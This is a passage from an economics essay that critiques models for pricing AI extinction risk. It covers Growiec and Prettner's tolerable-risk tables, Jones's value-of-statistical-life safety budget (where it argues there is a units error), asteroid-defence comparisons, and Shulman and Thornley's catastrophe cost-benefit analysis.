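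If the risk comes immediately at takeover, ρ is 3% and AI growth is 30%, the published tables give a tolerable probability of 45% with log utility, 0.28% with η = 1.5 and about 0.001% with η = 2. (One passage in the text misprints 0.28% as 0.0028%.) With η = 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty, because endless fast growth gives infinite welfare.

Much of the fall from 45% to 0.001% comes from where the utility function places zero, rather than from risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner give death a utility of zero, and their function also reaches zero when consumption is 1. Their results can be reproduced by setting today's consumption at about 47,000. If the unit is a dollar a year, life is worth living at any consumption above about $1 a year. With η = 2, a person on $100 a year then has 99% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could provide, so a boom would add almost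 nothing for someone at today's consumption.

The next table shows the value of a year of life that this implies, and how the tolerable risk changes if that value is 6 years' consumption, as in Jones's model.

| η | Tolerable immediate risk, as published | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk if the value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
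| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At $47,000 of consumption a year, 430 years' worth is about $20 million and 47,000 years' worth is about $2.2 billion, and nobody spends money on safety as if one year of life were worth either amount. The tolerable risk still falls steeply as η rises, so the direction of Growiec and Prettner's result holds, but ordinary estimates of what people will pay to live don't imply their claim that AI would have to be almost completely safe.

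They keep the low values of η in the analysis partly because the decision may be made by a few political leaders or company heads, who seem unusually willing to take such risks. Jones also wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people. If so, log utility would describe how the choice is likely to be made rather than how it should be.

### Why patience works in both directions

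Growiec and Prettner also ask how late extinction would have to come for the planner to accept it as certain. With log utility and 30% growth, patience has opposite effects on the two answers:

| Pure time preference ρ | Tolerable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 267 years after takeover |
| 1% | 69% | 85 years |
| 3% | 45% | 42 years |
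| 5% | 34% | 30 years |

In the immediate gamble, the planner stakes one whole future to win another. Most of the extra consumption from fast growth comes late, so a lower ρ adds more to the value of the AI future than to the value of the ordinary one. With log utility, the tolerable risk is

(g_AI − g₀)/(g_AI + ρv),

where g_AI is growth with AI. As ρ falls to zero, this rises towards 94%. When extinction is certain at a fixed date, the planner instead gives up every year after that date and receives nothing for them. A lower ρ gives those years more weight, so the date has to be later.

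Growiec and Prettner write as though patience always raises tolerance of immediate risk, but their table shows this clearly only when η is 1 or less. With η = 1.5, lowering ρ from 3% to 0.2% reduces the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Welfare then approaches the same ceiling with or without AI, so a patient planner has little reason to risk extinction just to get there sooner.

The results under log utility are hard to accept as advice, because a planner with ρ at 3% would agree to everyone's certain death in 42 years, when people would be about 300,000 times richer than today. A planner with η = 1.5 would agree to extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. This planner would effectively never choose the AI if the hazard kept rising with the logarithm of consumption. If the hazard levelled off instead, the planner would tolerate a ceiling of 0.009% a year, compared with 1.7%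 under log utility. The figures for η = 1.5 use the same very high value of life as before, so they too are likely to be overcautious.

### Willingness to pay for a safe boom

Suppose that AI is coming anyway, and that people could remove the danger by giving up a fixed share of their consumption every year for ever. Growiec and Prettner calculate this share only for log utility, because with a higher η the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything. With ρ at 3% and growth at 30%, the shares are:

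| Risk removed | Share of consumption given up every year |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, then 1% chance of extinction after 50 years | 25% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction, then 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 93.9% |

For the pair of 1% risks, the share is at least 12% at every growth rate and discount rate they tried.

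These shares are so large partly because the people paying them expect a boom. For an immediate risk p, the share is

1 − e^(−p(v + g/ρ)).

In the second row, p is 0.1, v is 10.8 and g/ρ is 10, so almost half of the exponent comes from future growth. If people expected ordinary growth of 1.75%, they would give up 68% of their consumption instead of 87.5%. Giving up 87.5% leaves them with an eighth of their consumption at first, but 30% growth brings them back to today's level in seven years. The 87.5% describes what people would pay out of enormous future wealth, not a tax that today's economy could bear.

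Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but their calculation leaves out how much of the risk the money would remove.

### Faster through the danger, or slower into it

In the models discussed so far, the hazard comes with AI, and more growth means more risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, which he later extended with Philip Trammell, models a society that can reduce the hazard by spending on safety. As Growiec and Prettner describe the 2020 version, the yearly hazard rises with consumption and falls as society accumulates "safety goods". As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they put more of their resources into safety. The hazard first rises and then falls. Jones reports Aschenbrenner's suggestion that humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to be in serious danger but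 not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on protection.

In such a world, faster growth can save lives by shortening the dangerous period. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% a year until people are four times as rich as today, and then disappears. At 2% growth, reaching that level takes 69 years and the total risk is 29%. At 10% growth, it takes 14 years and the total risk is 7%.

That arithmetic assumes that the hazard depends on how rich people are, not on how quickly they became rich. If each new invention brings its own risk, the total risk is the same whether growth is fast or slow. If faster growth leaves less time for testing, it increases the total risk. The arithmetic also assumes that the rich society pays for safety. In the later version with Trammell, humanity avoids extinction in the long run only if the share of output devoted to reducing the risk approaches 100% quickly enough. Competing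 countries might never devote that much, and an AI with fixed goals that had taken over might not either.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). According to Jones's summary, they find that it can be best to delay adopting a technology that promises large benefits but also large, partly irreversible harms.

Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of being harmless and worth 100, and a 30% chance of causing damage of 200. Adopting it now is worth 10 on average. Waiting a year reveals whether it is harmful but reduces the value of a harmless technology to 95, so waiting is worth 66.5 (70% of 95). If society could instead withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 10, adopting now would be worth 67, slightly more than waiting. The difference between 67 and 10 is due entirely to irreversibility. Extinction is the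 extreme case of irreversible harm, but waiting helps only if people learn something useful before they adopt the technology.

Houlden tested a six-month delay before using an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly hazard, and assumed the pause would lower the later hazard by 5% or 10% of its value. The pause raised welfare only when η was low and either the discount rate was also low or the hazard fell by 10%. The largest gain was 3.3%. In the other cases, the loss from delaying the boom outweighed the added safety. The result depends on the assumed reduction in hazard, and could reverse if researchers learned twice as much during the pause.

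Someone deciding whether to speed up or slow down AI therefore needs to know what makes it safer over time. The case for speed is stronger if safety comes mainly from wealth, and the case for delay is stronger if it comes from research and testing that take years however rich people are. Economic theory can't settle which is true, because the answer depends on how safety research works.

### The links in a full model

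A model of AI risk comparable to DICE would have to trace each step from investment to harm and show how policy changes it. Existing models base some of these steps on measurements and others on assumptions.

| Link | What the models use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Investment to capability | Epoch AI's effective compute | Chip prices and measured gains from larger training runs |
| Capability to growth | A simple rule for which tasks AI automates, or an assumed growth rate of 5% to 40% | Some on past automation, none on an economy that runs without human labour |
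| Capability to hazard | Jones's made-up 1% or 2% a year, or four probabilities that experts have not estimated | Opinions about the total risk |
| Hazard to harm | Everyone dies, at once or at a chosen date | History for wars and epidemics, none for extinction |
| Harm to welfare | A value of life and a value of η | Choices people make about small risks to themselves |
| Safety work to hazard | A reduction chosen by the modeller | None of the models uses measured data |

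The last link, the share of the risk that spending can remove, is as important as the hazard itself. In his 2025 slides, Jones treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This is an honest way to represent ignorance about the share, but running the model more times cannot reduce that ignorance.

A full model would also have to account for the link between growth and extinction risk. Jones points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten everyone's survival. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will be powerful, with 10% growth and a 6% risk of extinction, or weak, with ordinary growth and no risk. The 10% growth comes only with the 6% risk, which is above Jones's limit of 4.9% for η = 2, so under the model, the gamble is not worth taking. An analyst who compared that growth with the average risk of 3% would wrongly accept it.

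A better model would also need more than one decision-maker. GATE, Jones's models and Growiec and Prettner's all have a single planner who chooses for humanity. Real developers compete, and a company that slows down bears the full cost while everyone shares the added safety. Modelling rival companies and governments could show how much risk they would take in practice, and how a tax, a licence or an agreement would change that.

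With every link in place, a modeller could calculate a social cost of compute, like the social cost of carbon, by running the model with and without a little extra compute. If another billion dollars' worth of chips raised the chance of extinction by one in ten million, the expected number of deaths would be 800, and a regulator could weigh that against the extra output. Physics establishes the sign of carbon's effect and narrows the estimates of its size, but even the sign is uncertain for compute, because developers can use the same chips to build a more dangerous system or to test whether an existing one is safe.

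## Pricing AI risk by the lives at stake

If a decision about AI adds 800 expected deaths, a regulator needs a dollar value for each death to weigh the harm against the extra output. American agencies have used such a figure, called the value of a statistical life, since the 1980s. It is now about $10 million or a little more. Jones (2025) applies it to a whole population to work out how much a country should spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone. His main calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on how much weight future generations get.

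Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Platypus Economics, economist Justin Wolfers's newsletter, disclosed this in September 2026 and noted that the paper predates the move.

### What the $10 million measures

Despite its name, the value of a statistical life measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not the price of any particular person's life. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and expect one fewer death.

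Economists measure this willingness to pay by observing what people do or by asking them in surveys. For example, if two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it are accepting $10 million per expected death. The EPA took its standard value from 26 studies, 21 of wages and five of survey answers. Both methods have weaknesses, since workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. An older method counted only what the person who died would have earned. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026) points out that this leaves out the enjoyment of being alive.

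The EPA values a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, and its analysts update that figure to the year of each study. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. Jones's $10 million is therefore on the low side.

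These values are the most that a life-saving rule should cost per life saved, and many rules cost far less. According to Platypus Economics, airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. That makes airbags a bargain, but it doesn't mean that Americans value a life at $1.2 million.

Official practice is less settled than it was when Jones wrote. The Los Angeles Times article *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026) reports that the EPA will no longer put a dollar value on the deaths prevented by rules on fine particles and ozone, though it will still estimate what the rules cost businesses. The EPA argued that precise estimates made the public think the agency understood the effects better than it did, an objection that would apply much more strongly to AI.

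Jones multiplies $10 million by 1% to get $100,000. A 1% risk is 1,000 times the risk in the EPA's example, so each person would pay 1,000 times $100. This assumes that people would pay the same rate for the last reduction in risk as for the first. But EPA rules change the risk of death by at most about 1 in 1,000 a year, and someone who has already paid $50,000 will be less willing to spend another dollar.

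How much this matters depends on how quickly people have to pay. With η = 2 and yearly consumption of $56,000, the American average that Jones uses, someone who had to pay within one year would give up at most 64% of that year's consumption, or $36,000. Over ten years, the same person would give up at most 15% a year, or about $85,000 in total. The $100,000 figure is a fair approximation if people can spread the payments over ten years, but much too high if they have to pay within one.

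Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, also found that willingness to pay rises less than proportionally with the mortality rate. They calculated that society would give up 28% of one year's consumption to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%, and 41% to avoid a rate of 0.81%. The second rate is 84% higher than the first, but the willingness to pay is only 46% higher.

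### From spending to 15.8% of GDP

Jones's model has one decision. For a period of ten years, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or the danger is over. The person maximises

u(consumption now) + (1 − R) × β × V,

where R is the extinction risk, V is the welfare from the rest of life, and β is a discount for the ten-year wait. At the best level of spending, the last dollar's cost in welfare equals its benefit, a condition that Jones rearranges into

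s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product is 0.018, so a budget of about 1.8% of GDP.

That is only a rough guide, because both effectiveness and risk change as spending rises. In Jones's baseline, each year's GDP spent on safety halves what is left of the removable half of the 1% risk. Spending a share s of income for ten years uses 10s years' GDP, so

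R = 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10s).

Jones also adjusts the value of life because the danger arrives after ten years. An American aged 40 has about 40 years left now but will have only 30 then, so the value falls from $10 million to $7.5 million, or 135 years of consumption. Discounting at 1% a year for ten years reduces this to 122 years.

With η = 2, the best share then satisfies

1/(1 − s)² = 4.2 × 2^(−10s).

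The left side is the welfare lost by spending another dollar, which rises as people have less left to consume. The right side is the benefit, which starts at 4.2 (0.5% × 10 × log 2 × 122) and halves with every further 10% of GDP spent.

| Share of GDP spent each year | Cost of another dollar | Benefit of another dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 15.8% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.1 |

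The two sides meet at 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The model treats consumption and GDP as the same thing, but American GDP per head is about $85,000. Dividing the $10 million by $85,000 instead of $56,000 gives 118 years and lowers the best share to about 11%.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year would cost more than the lives it saves are worth by the calculation's own measure. Over ten years it adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, or about $134,000 per American. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The programme therefore costs about $40 million for every life it saves, four times the value the calculation started from. Jones also puts the value of eliminating all of the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, so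 no total budget larger than that can be worth its cost.

The equation has a units error, at least in the March 2025 draft. The right side measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the left side counts the welfare lost in only one year, although the spending lowers consumption in all ten years. When the cost covers every year, the first dollar of spending costs 10 and brings a benefit of 4.2, so the best budget in the baseline is zero.

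Jones's rough estimate of 5% to 10% of income a year avoids this problem because it spreads a single sum over the whole period. But those payments are for removing the entire 1% risk, and the model's recommended spending to remove a third of it is higher.

Counting ten years' cost instead of one has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's published budgets are right for risks ten times larger than the ones he assumes. A budget of 15.8% of GDP is the best response to a 10% risk of extinction, and 8.3% is the best response to a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but he chose 1% to be cautious. The model can still justify a very large budget if the risk is as high as the survey's medians, but not if it is 1%.

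The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), repeats in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios.

### Which assumptions decide the budget

Jones changed the baseline assumptions one at a time. The last column recalculates his results with a full cost for every year of spending.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP a year, as published | With every year's cost counted |
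|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
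| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 4.9% |

Some of the zeros are less firm than others. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the first dollar almost breaks even, and a slightly higher value of life would justify some spending. In the last row, Jones adds a future generation as large as today's population, whose members each have twice as much life ahead as a 40-year-old. Even that limited concern for the future justifies a large budget.

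The budget can shrink when spending becomes more effective. In the published column, it falls from 15.8% in the baseline to 12.5% when spending is more effective, because a smaller sum removes most of the risk that spending can remove. It also falls, to 7.2%, when spending is less effective than in the baseline.

The condition for spending nothing comes from looking at the first dollar. Write W for the value of eliminating the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP, and ξ for the share of that risk that a year's GDP would remove. In Jones's equation, the first dollar costs 1 and brings a benefit of about ξ × T × W, where T is the number of years. The best budget is therefore zero if

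ξ × T × W < 1.

In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The exact version replaces ξ with −log(1 − ξ) and gives 4.2. By Jones's equation, spending would stop being worthwhile if the risk were below 0.24%, if less than 12% of it were removable, or if spending a year's GDP removed less than 15% of the removable part.

When the cost is counted in every year, T cancels and the condition becomes −log(1 − ξ) × W < 1. This makes more sense, since paying the same total in smaller yearly amounts shouldn't make each dollar better at reducing risk. Under this condition, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is at least about 2.4%, assuming the other baseline assumptions hold.

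To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the effectiveness of a year's GDP from 0% to 99%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

| | Average budget | Runs with at least 1% of GDP | Runs with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 8.1% | 65% | 33% |
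| One future generation counts too | 18.4% | 84% | 15% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 87% | 13% |

These results contain the same error. If every year's cost were counted, the budget would be zero in more than four-fifths of the runs using the first set of ranges and in about half of those using the third.

The recommended budget is zero in a third of the published runs and averages about 12% in the rest. Nobody knows which group of runs is closer to the truth, and the overall average of 8.1% depends on ranges that Jones chose without data. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", though he could not name it.

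### A decade of discounting

Discounting has much less influence on the result. The next table varies the annual discount factor, the weight given to welfare a year later, and holds the value of life fixed. That value already reflects people's impatience about their own later years, because it comes from their choices about risky jobs and their answers to surveys. The discount factor therefore applies only to the ten-year wait.

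| Annual discount factor | Value of eliminating the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP | Best budget by Jones's equation | Smallest risk worth spending on, with every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 15.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.97 | 50% | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 11.4% | 3.6% |

Raising the annual discount rate from about 1% to 5% lowers willingness to pay by a third, and halving the assumed risk lowers it by half. The effectiveness of spending matters more. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, spending is worthwhile once the risk reaches 1.0%, but that threshold rises to 7.3% if it would remove only 20%.

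In Jones's equation, the baseline budget stays above zero at any discount rate below 14% a year. Discounting matters more if the danger is further away. If it is twenty years away, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 halves the budget, from 10.2% to 5.1%.

Most economists' discount rates also lie within a few percentage points of one another, whereas Jones had only expert opinion on the extinction risk and no data on how far spending would reduce it. For his baseline, he simply took the middle of the range for two unknowns, assuming that half of the risk could be removed and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that share.

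### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones first compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, without using a model. The pandemic killed around 0.3% of Americans, and the country gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit the deaths. If experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, a comparable effort might be worthwhile.

Taken literally, the comparison supports a smaller budget than the model does. If a 0.3% risk justifies spending 4% of GDP, a 1% risk proportionally justifies about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year over ten years.

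The benefit of the response is the deaths it prevented, so the 0.3% of people who died despite it is the wrong measure. At $85,000 of GDP per head, 4% comes to $3,400 each, which is worth paying if it lowers the average risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, which is about 116,000 American lives. The response may well have saved more, but that depends on how well distancing worked, and the figure for AI safety research could be quite different.

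No one chose the 4% as a budget, either. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, 2020) found that consumer traffic at American businesses fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions explained only seven. People mostly stayed at home because they were afraid of infection. The episode shows that individuals will give up a lot to protect themselves, but it is much weaker evidence of what voters will pay in taxes to reduce a danger they can't avoid by staying at home. Jones himself writes that there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount.

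*Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* (Newbold, Ashworth and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the best response depends on whether the value of a statistical life stays constant for large risks. In their model, 0.89% of the population dies if nobody does anything. With a constant value, the best distancing policy cuts contacts by 62% for 11 months and prevents nearly all of the deaths. If people become less willing to pay as they give up more, the best policy cuts contacts by 34% for four and a half months and prevents 23% of the deaths. The net benefit drops from 45% of a year's GDP to 10%.

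They also compared distancing with frequent testing. Under the more cautious assumption about the value of life, the best testing policy had a net benefit of 25% of GDP, more than twice that of distancing. The same value of life can therefore justify very different budgets, depending on the available tools.

The difference in victims' ages makes the comparison with Covid-19 understate the value of preventing extinction. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* notes that an analyst might use a lower value of life for Covid-19 because it mostly killed older people. Hall and colleagues account for this by multiplying the mortality rate by the value of a year of life and by the victims' remaining life expectancy. Extinction would kill people of every age, so more years of life would be lost at the same mortality rate.

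### What asteroid defence reveals

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that his benchmarks apply to extinction. Jones adds up what people would pay to lower their individual risks. Society may not value its own survival at that total, and may have been willing to spend much less on preventing extinction.

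The sum is easier to defend as a minimum than as a full value. A selfish person cares equally about her chance of dying in the next decade whether she would die alone or with everyone else. If she cares about her children, or anyone else living after her, extinction is worse to her than her own death. The sum could be too high only if people care less about dying when everyone else dies too, or if their choices about small risks are a poor guide to how they value the risk of extinction.

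Chevalier's second objection is that the benefits of AI safety cross borders. If one country makes AI safer, everyone's risk falls, and other countries have less reason to pay. During the Covid pandemic, by contrast, someone who stayed at home in 2020 mainly protected herself and the people around her, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

The baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove 50% of the removable risk. If that means the whole world's GDP, and the United States, which produces about a quarter of it, acts alone, then spending a year of American GDP would remove 16%. Even by Jones's published equation, the best American budget would fall from 15.8% of GDP to about 1.5%.

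To find out what governments really pay to prevent extinction, Chevalier looked at asteroid defence. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby objects 140 metres or more across, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft successfully changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Her calculation has four steps:

- An asteroid that could end civilisation arrives about once in 700,000 years, and one that could destroy a city about once in 20,000 years. The United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface, so the yearly chance of a strike that devastates it is about 2.4 in a million.
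- NASA's work may have halved that chance, which over ten years lowers the risk by 12 in a million.
- Among 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 expected lives.
- The work cost about $3 billion on a generous estimate, or roughly $0.75 million per life.

Jones's corresponding benchmark is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

The calculation treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the country's whole population. Counting only the larger asteroids gives 2,400 expected lives and a cost of about $1.2 million each, the same as for airbags. But those asteroids threaten everyone, and if all eight billion lives count, the cost falls to around $50,000 per life.

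As the airbags show, a low cost per life saved may mean only that the first lives were cheap to save, not that people place a low value on life. Chevalier deals with this by assuming constant returns, which means that halving the remaining risk would have cost no more per life than the work already done. On that assumption, a government that valued lives at $7.5 million would have kept spending. But if the next improvement would cost ten times as much per life, stopping here is consistent with Jones's figure. Chevalier acknowledges that weaker returns would raise the implied value of a life, though she thinks spending is probably low anyway.

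Public opposition can't explain the low spending. She cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults put asteroid defence among NASA's top priorities and only 9% said NASA should not do it. One explanation she considers is that people care about extinction but can't judge whether governments are spending enough on very unlikely events. Judging this would be even harder for AI, where there is no equivalent to astronomers' counts of asteroids.

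### What the normative claim can answer

Jones can reply that he is calculating what society ought to spend, and that a government's neglect of a danger doesn't show that the danger is unimportant. This is a good answer to the asteroid figures, because if actual budgets always revealed the right value, no government could ever spend too little on anything. But the same reply weakens his use of Covid-19, since it means that high spending on a pandemic isn't evidence of what ought to be spent either. His case therefore has to rest on what individuals pay to reduce their own risks.

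The reply also leaves open who should pay, and it can't make up for missing evidence about what the money would achieve. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs each American about $8,500, so at $10 million per life it has to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points to justify its cost. In Jones's baseline, it lowers the chance by only 0.034 points. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, the same spending would lower it by 0.17 points, twice what is needed.

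A small budget could pass a cost-benefit test more easily than a large one, because the best projects may save far more lives per dollar than Jones's formula implies. In his baseline, the first billion dollars saves about 38 expected American lives, at $26 million each. A billion-dollar research programme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 340, at about $3 million each.

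## Whether such figures should set the safety budget

A government could use these figures to decide whether particular projects are worth their cost, without letting a model set the total budget. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley do this for a list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude, without giving any weight to distant generations, that the United States spends far too little on all three.

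### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Over a century, he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years.

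Their measures include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The whole list would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They value the benefit as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
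- Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by about 60%, even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, and that alone covers the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. That raises the ratio of benefits to costs to about 8 (they say "over 5"), and valuing a life at $11.8 million with a 3% discount rate raises it above 20.

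One argument for using such figures is consistency. Before discounting, the list costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves, well below the $7 million or more that officials accept for road safety. A government needs a reason to hold spending on pandemics to a much stricter standard than spending on crash barriers.

The other argument for using such figures is that they are open to scrutiny, as climate models are. Critics can see which number to dispute, in this case the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them, which makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

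Shulman and Thornley leave out distant generations for political reasons as well as moral ones. If the loss of all future people counts as an overwhelming harm, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in extinction risk, and voters would not put up with a government that acted on this. They would therefore fund measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, only as far as today's citizens are willing to pay. If Americans would give $5 a year each, the budget for refuges would be $1.65 billion a year.

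They expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as an unlimited one, because returns diminish steeply and each measure reduces the benefit of the others. If an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading widely, and then a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance remove half a percentage point. Early detection that halves the second chance then removes another quarter of a point, although it would have removed half a point on its own.

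Shulman and Thornley also accept that a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone. They call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and they note that the risk may be lower in this decade than in later ones. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of their total, or $1 billion a year. So although they argue for spending much more on AI safety, their budget for it is hundreds of times smaller than the 1% of GDP that Jones's model supports in most scenarios.

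### What the world spends now

Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing global catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), where an OOM is a factor of ten, gives just over $100 million worldwide for 2024 but does not explain what the figure counts.

The main doubt is whether either figure includes the computing power that AI companies use for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to superintelligence alignment over four years. Gan's model assumes that a leading company uses 5% of its compute for safety. For a company that spent $10 billion a year on compute, 5% would be $500 million, five times the published estimate for the whole world.

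| | Dollars a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, present spending | under $100 million | Work to reduce global catastrophic risk from AI |
| Impatient_Longtermist, 2024 | just over $100 million | "AI safety" worldwide, not defined |
| Shulman and Thornley, proposed | up to $1 billion | AI safety and governance paid for by the United States |
| Jones, 1% of US GDP | $290 billion | All spending that lowers extinction risk from AI |
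| Jones, baseline of 15.8% | $4.6 trillion | The same |

Jones's lowest figure is about 2,900 times the published estimates of spending. If those estimates missed nine-tenths of the spending, his figure would still be 290 times the actual amount. But a large gap does not prove that the next dollar would be well spent. In Jones's baseline, the optimal spending is zero once every year's cost is counted.

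A reader's comment on the forum post objects that there are cheaper ways to save lives. Some charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, a two-thousandth of the $10 million at which Jones values a life. Shulman and Thornley's list would save at least five million expected lives worldwide for $80,000 each, or $16,000 if it lowered the risk by 0.5 points. Someone who values every life equally and ignores future generations should therefore fund the charities first. The post's author replies that Jones was writing for policymakers who weigh the lives of their own citizens.

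### Disputed probabilities and the next dollar

Ord's estimate of 10% over a century is about 1% per decade. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a 75% chance of losing control within 18 months, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A safety budget set in proportion to the probability would be dozens of times larger with the 75% figure than with Ord's.

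Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can reply that the money has to reduce the risk only slightly to be worth spending. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. If Ord's estimate of the risk is right, that is less than a 600th of the risk over a decade. If his estimate is a hundred times too high, the required reduction is still only about 15% of the risk.

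The same reply does not work for a very large budget. On these terms, spending 1% of US GDP a year for ten years would have to lower the risk by 0.45 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is nearly half of Ord's figure for the decade. If the danger were a hundred times smaller, even eliminating it would not justify the cost. So people who disagree about the probability can still agree to spend a billion dollars a year, but not hundreds of billions.

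Past losses can also justify spending on pandemic prevention. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost, even if nobody ever engineers a deadlier virus. AI has caused no disaster of that size, so past losses can't justify an AI safety budget in the same way.

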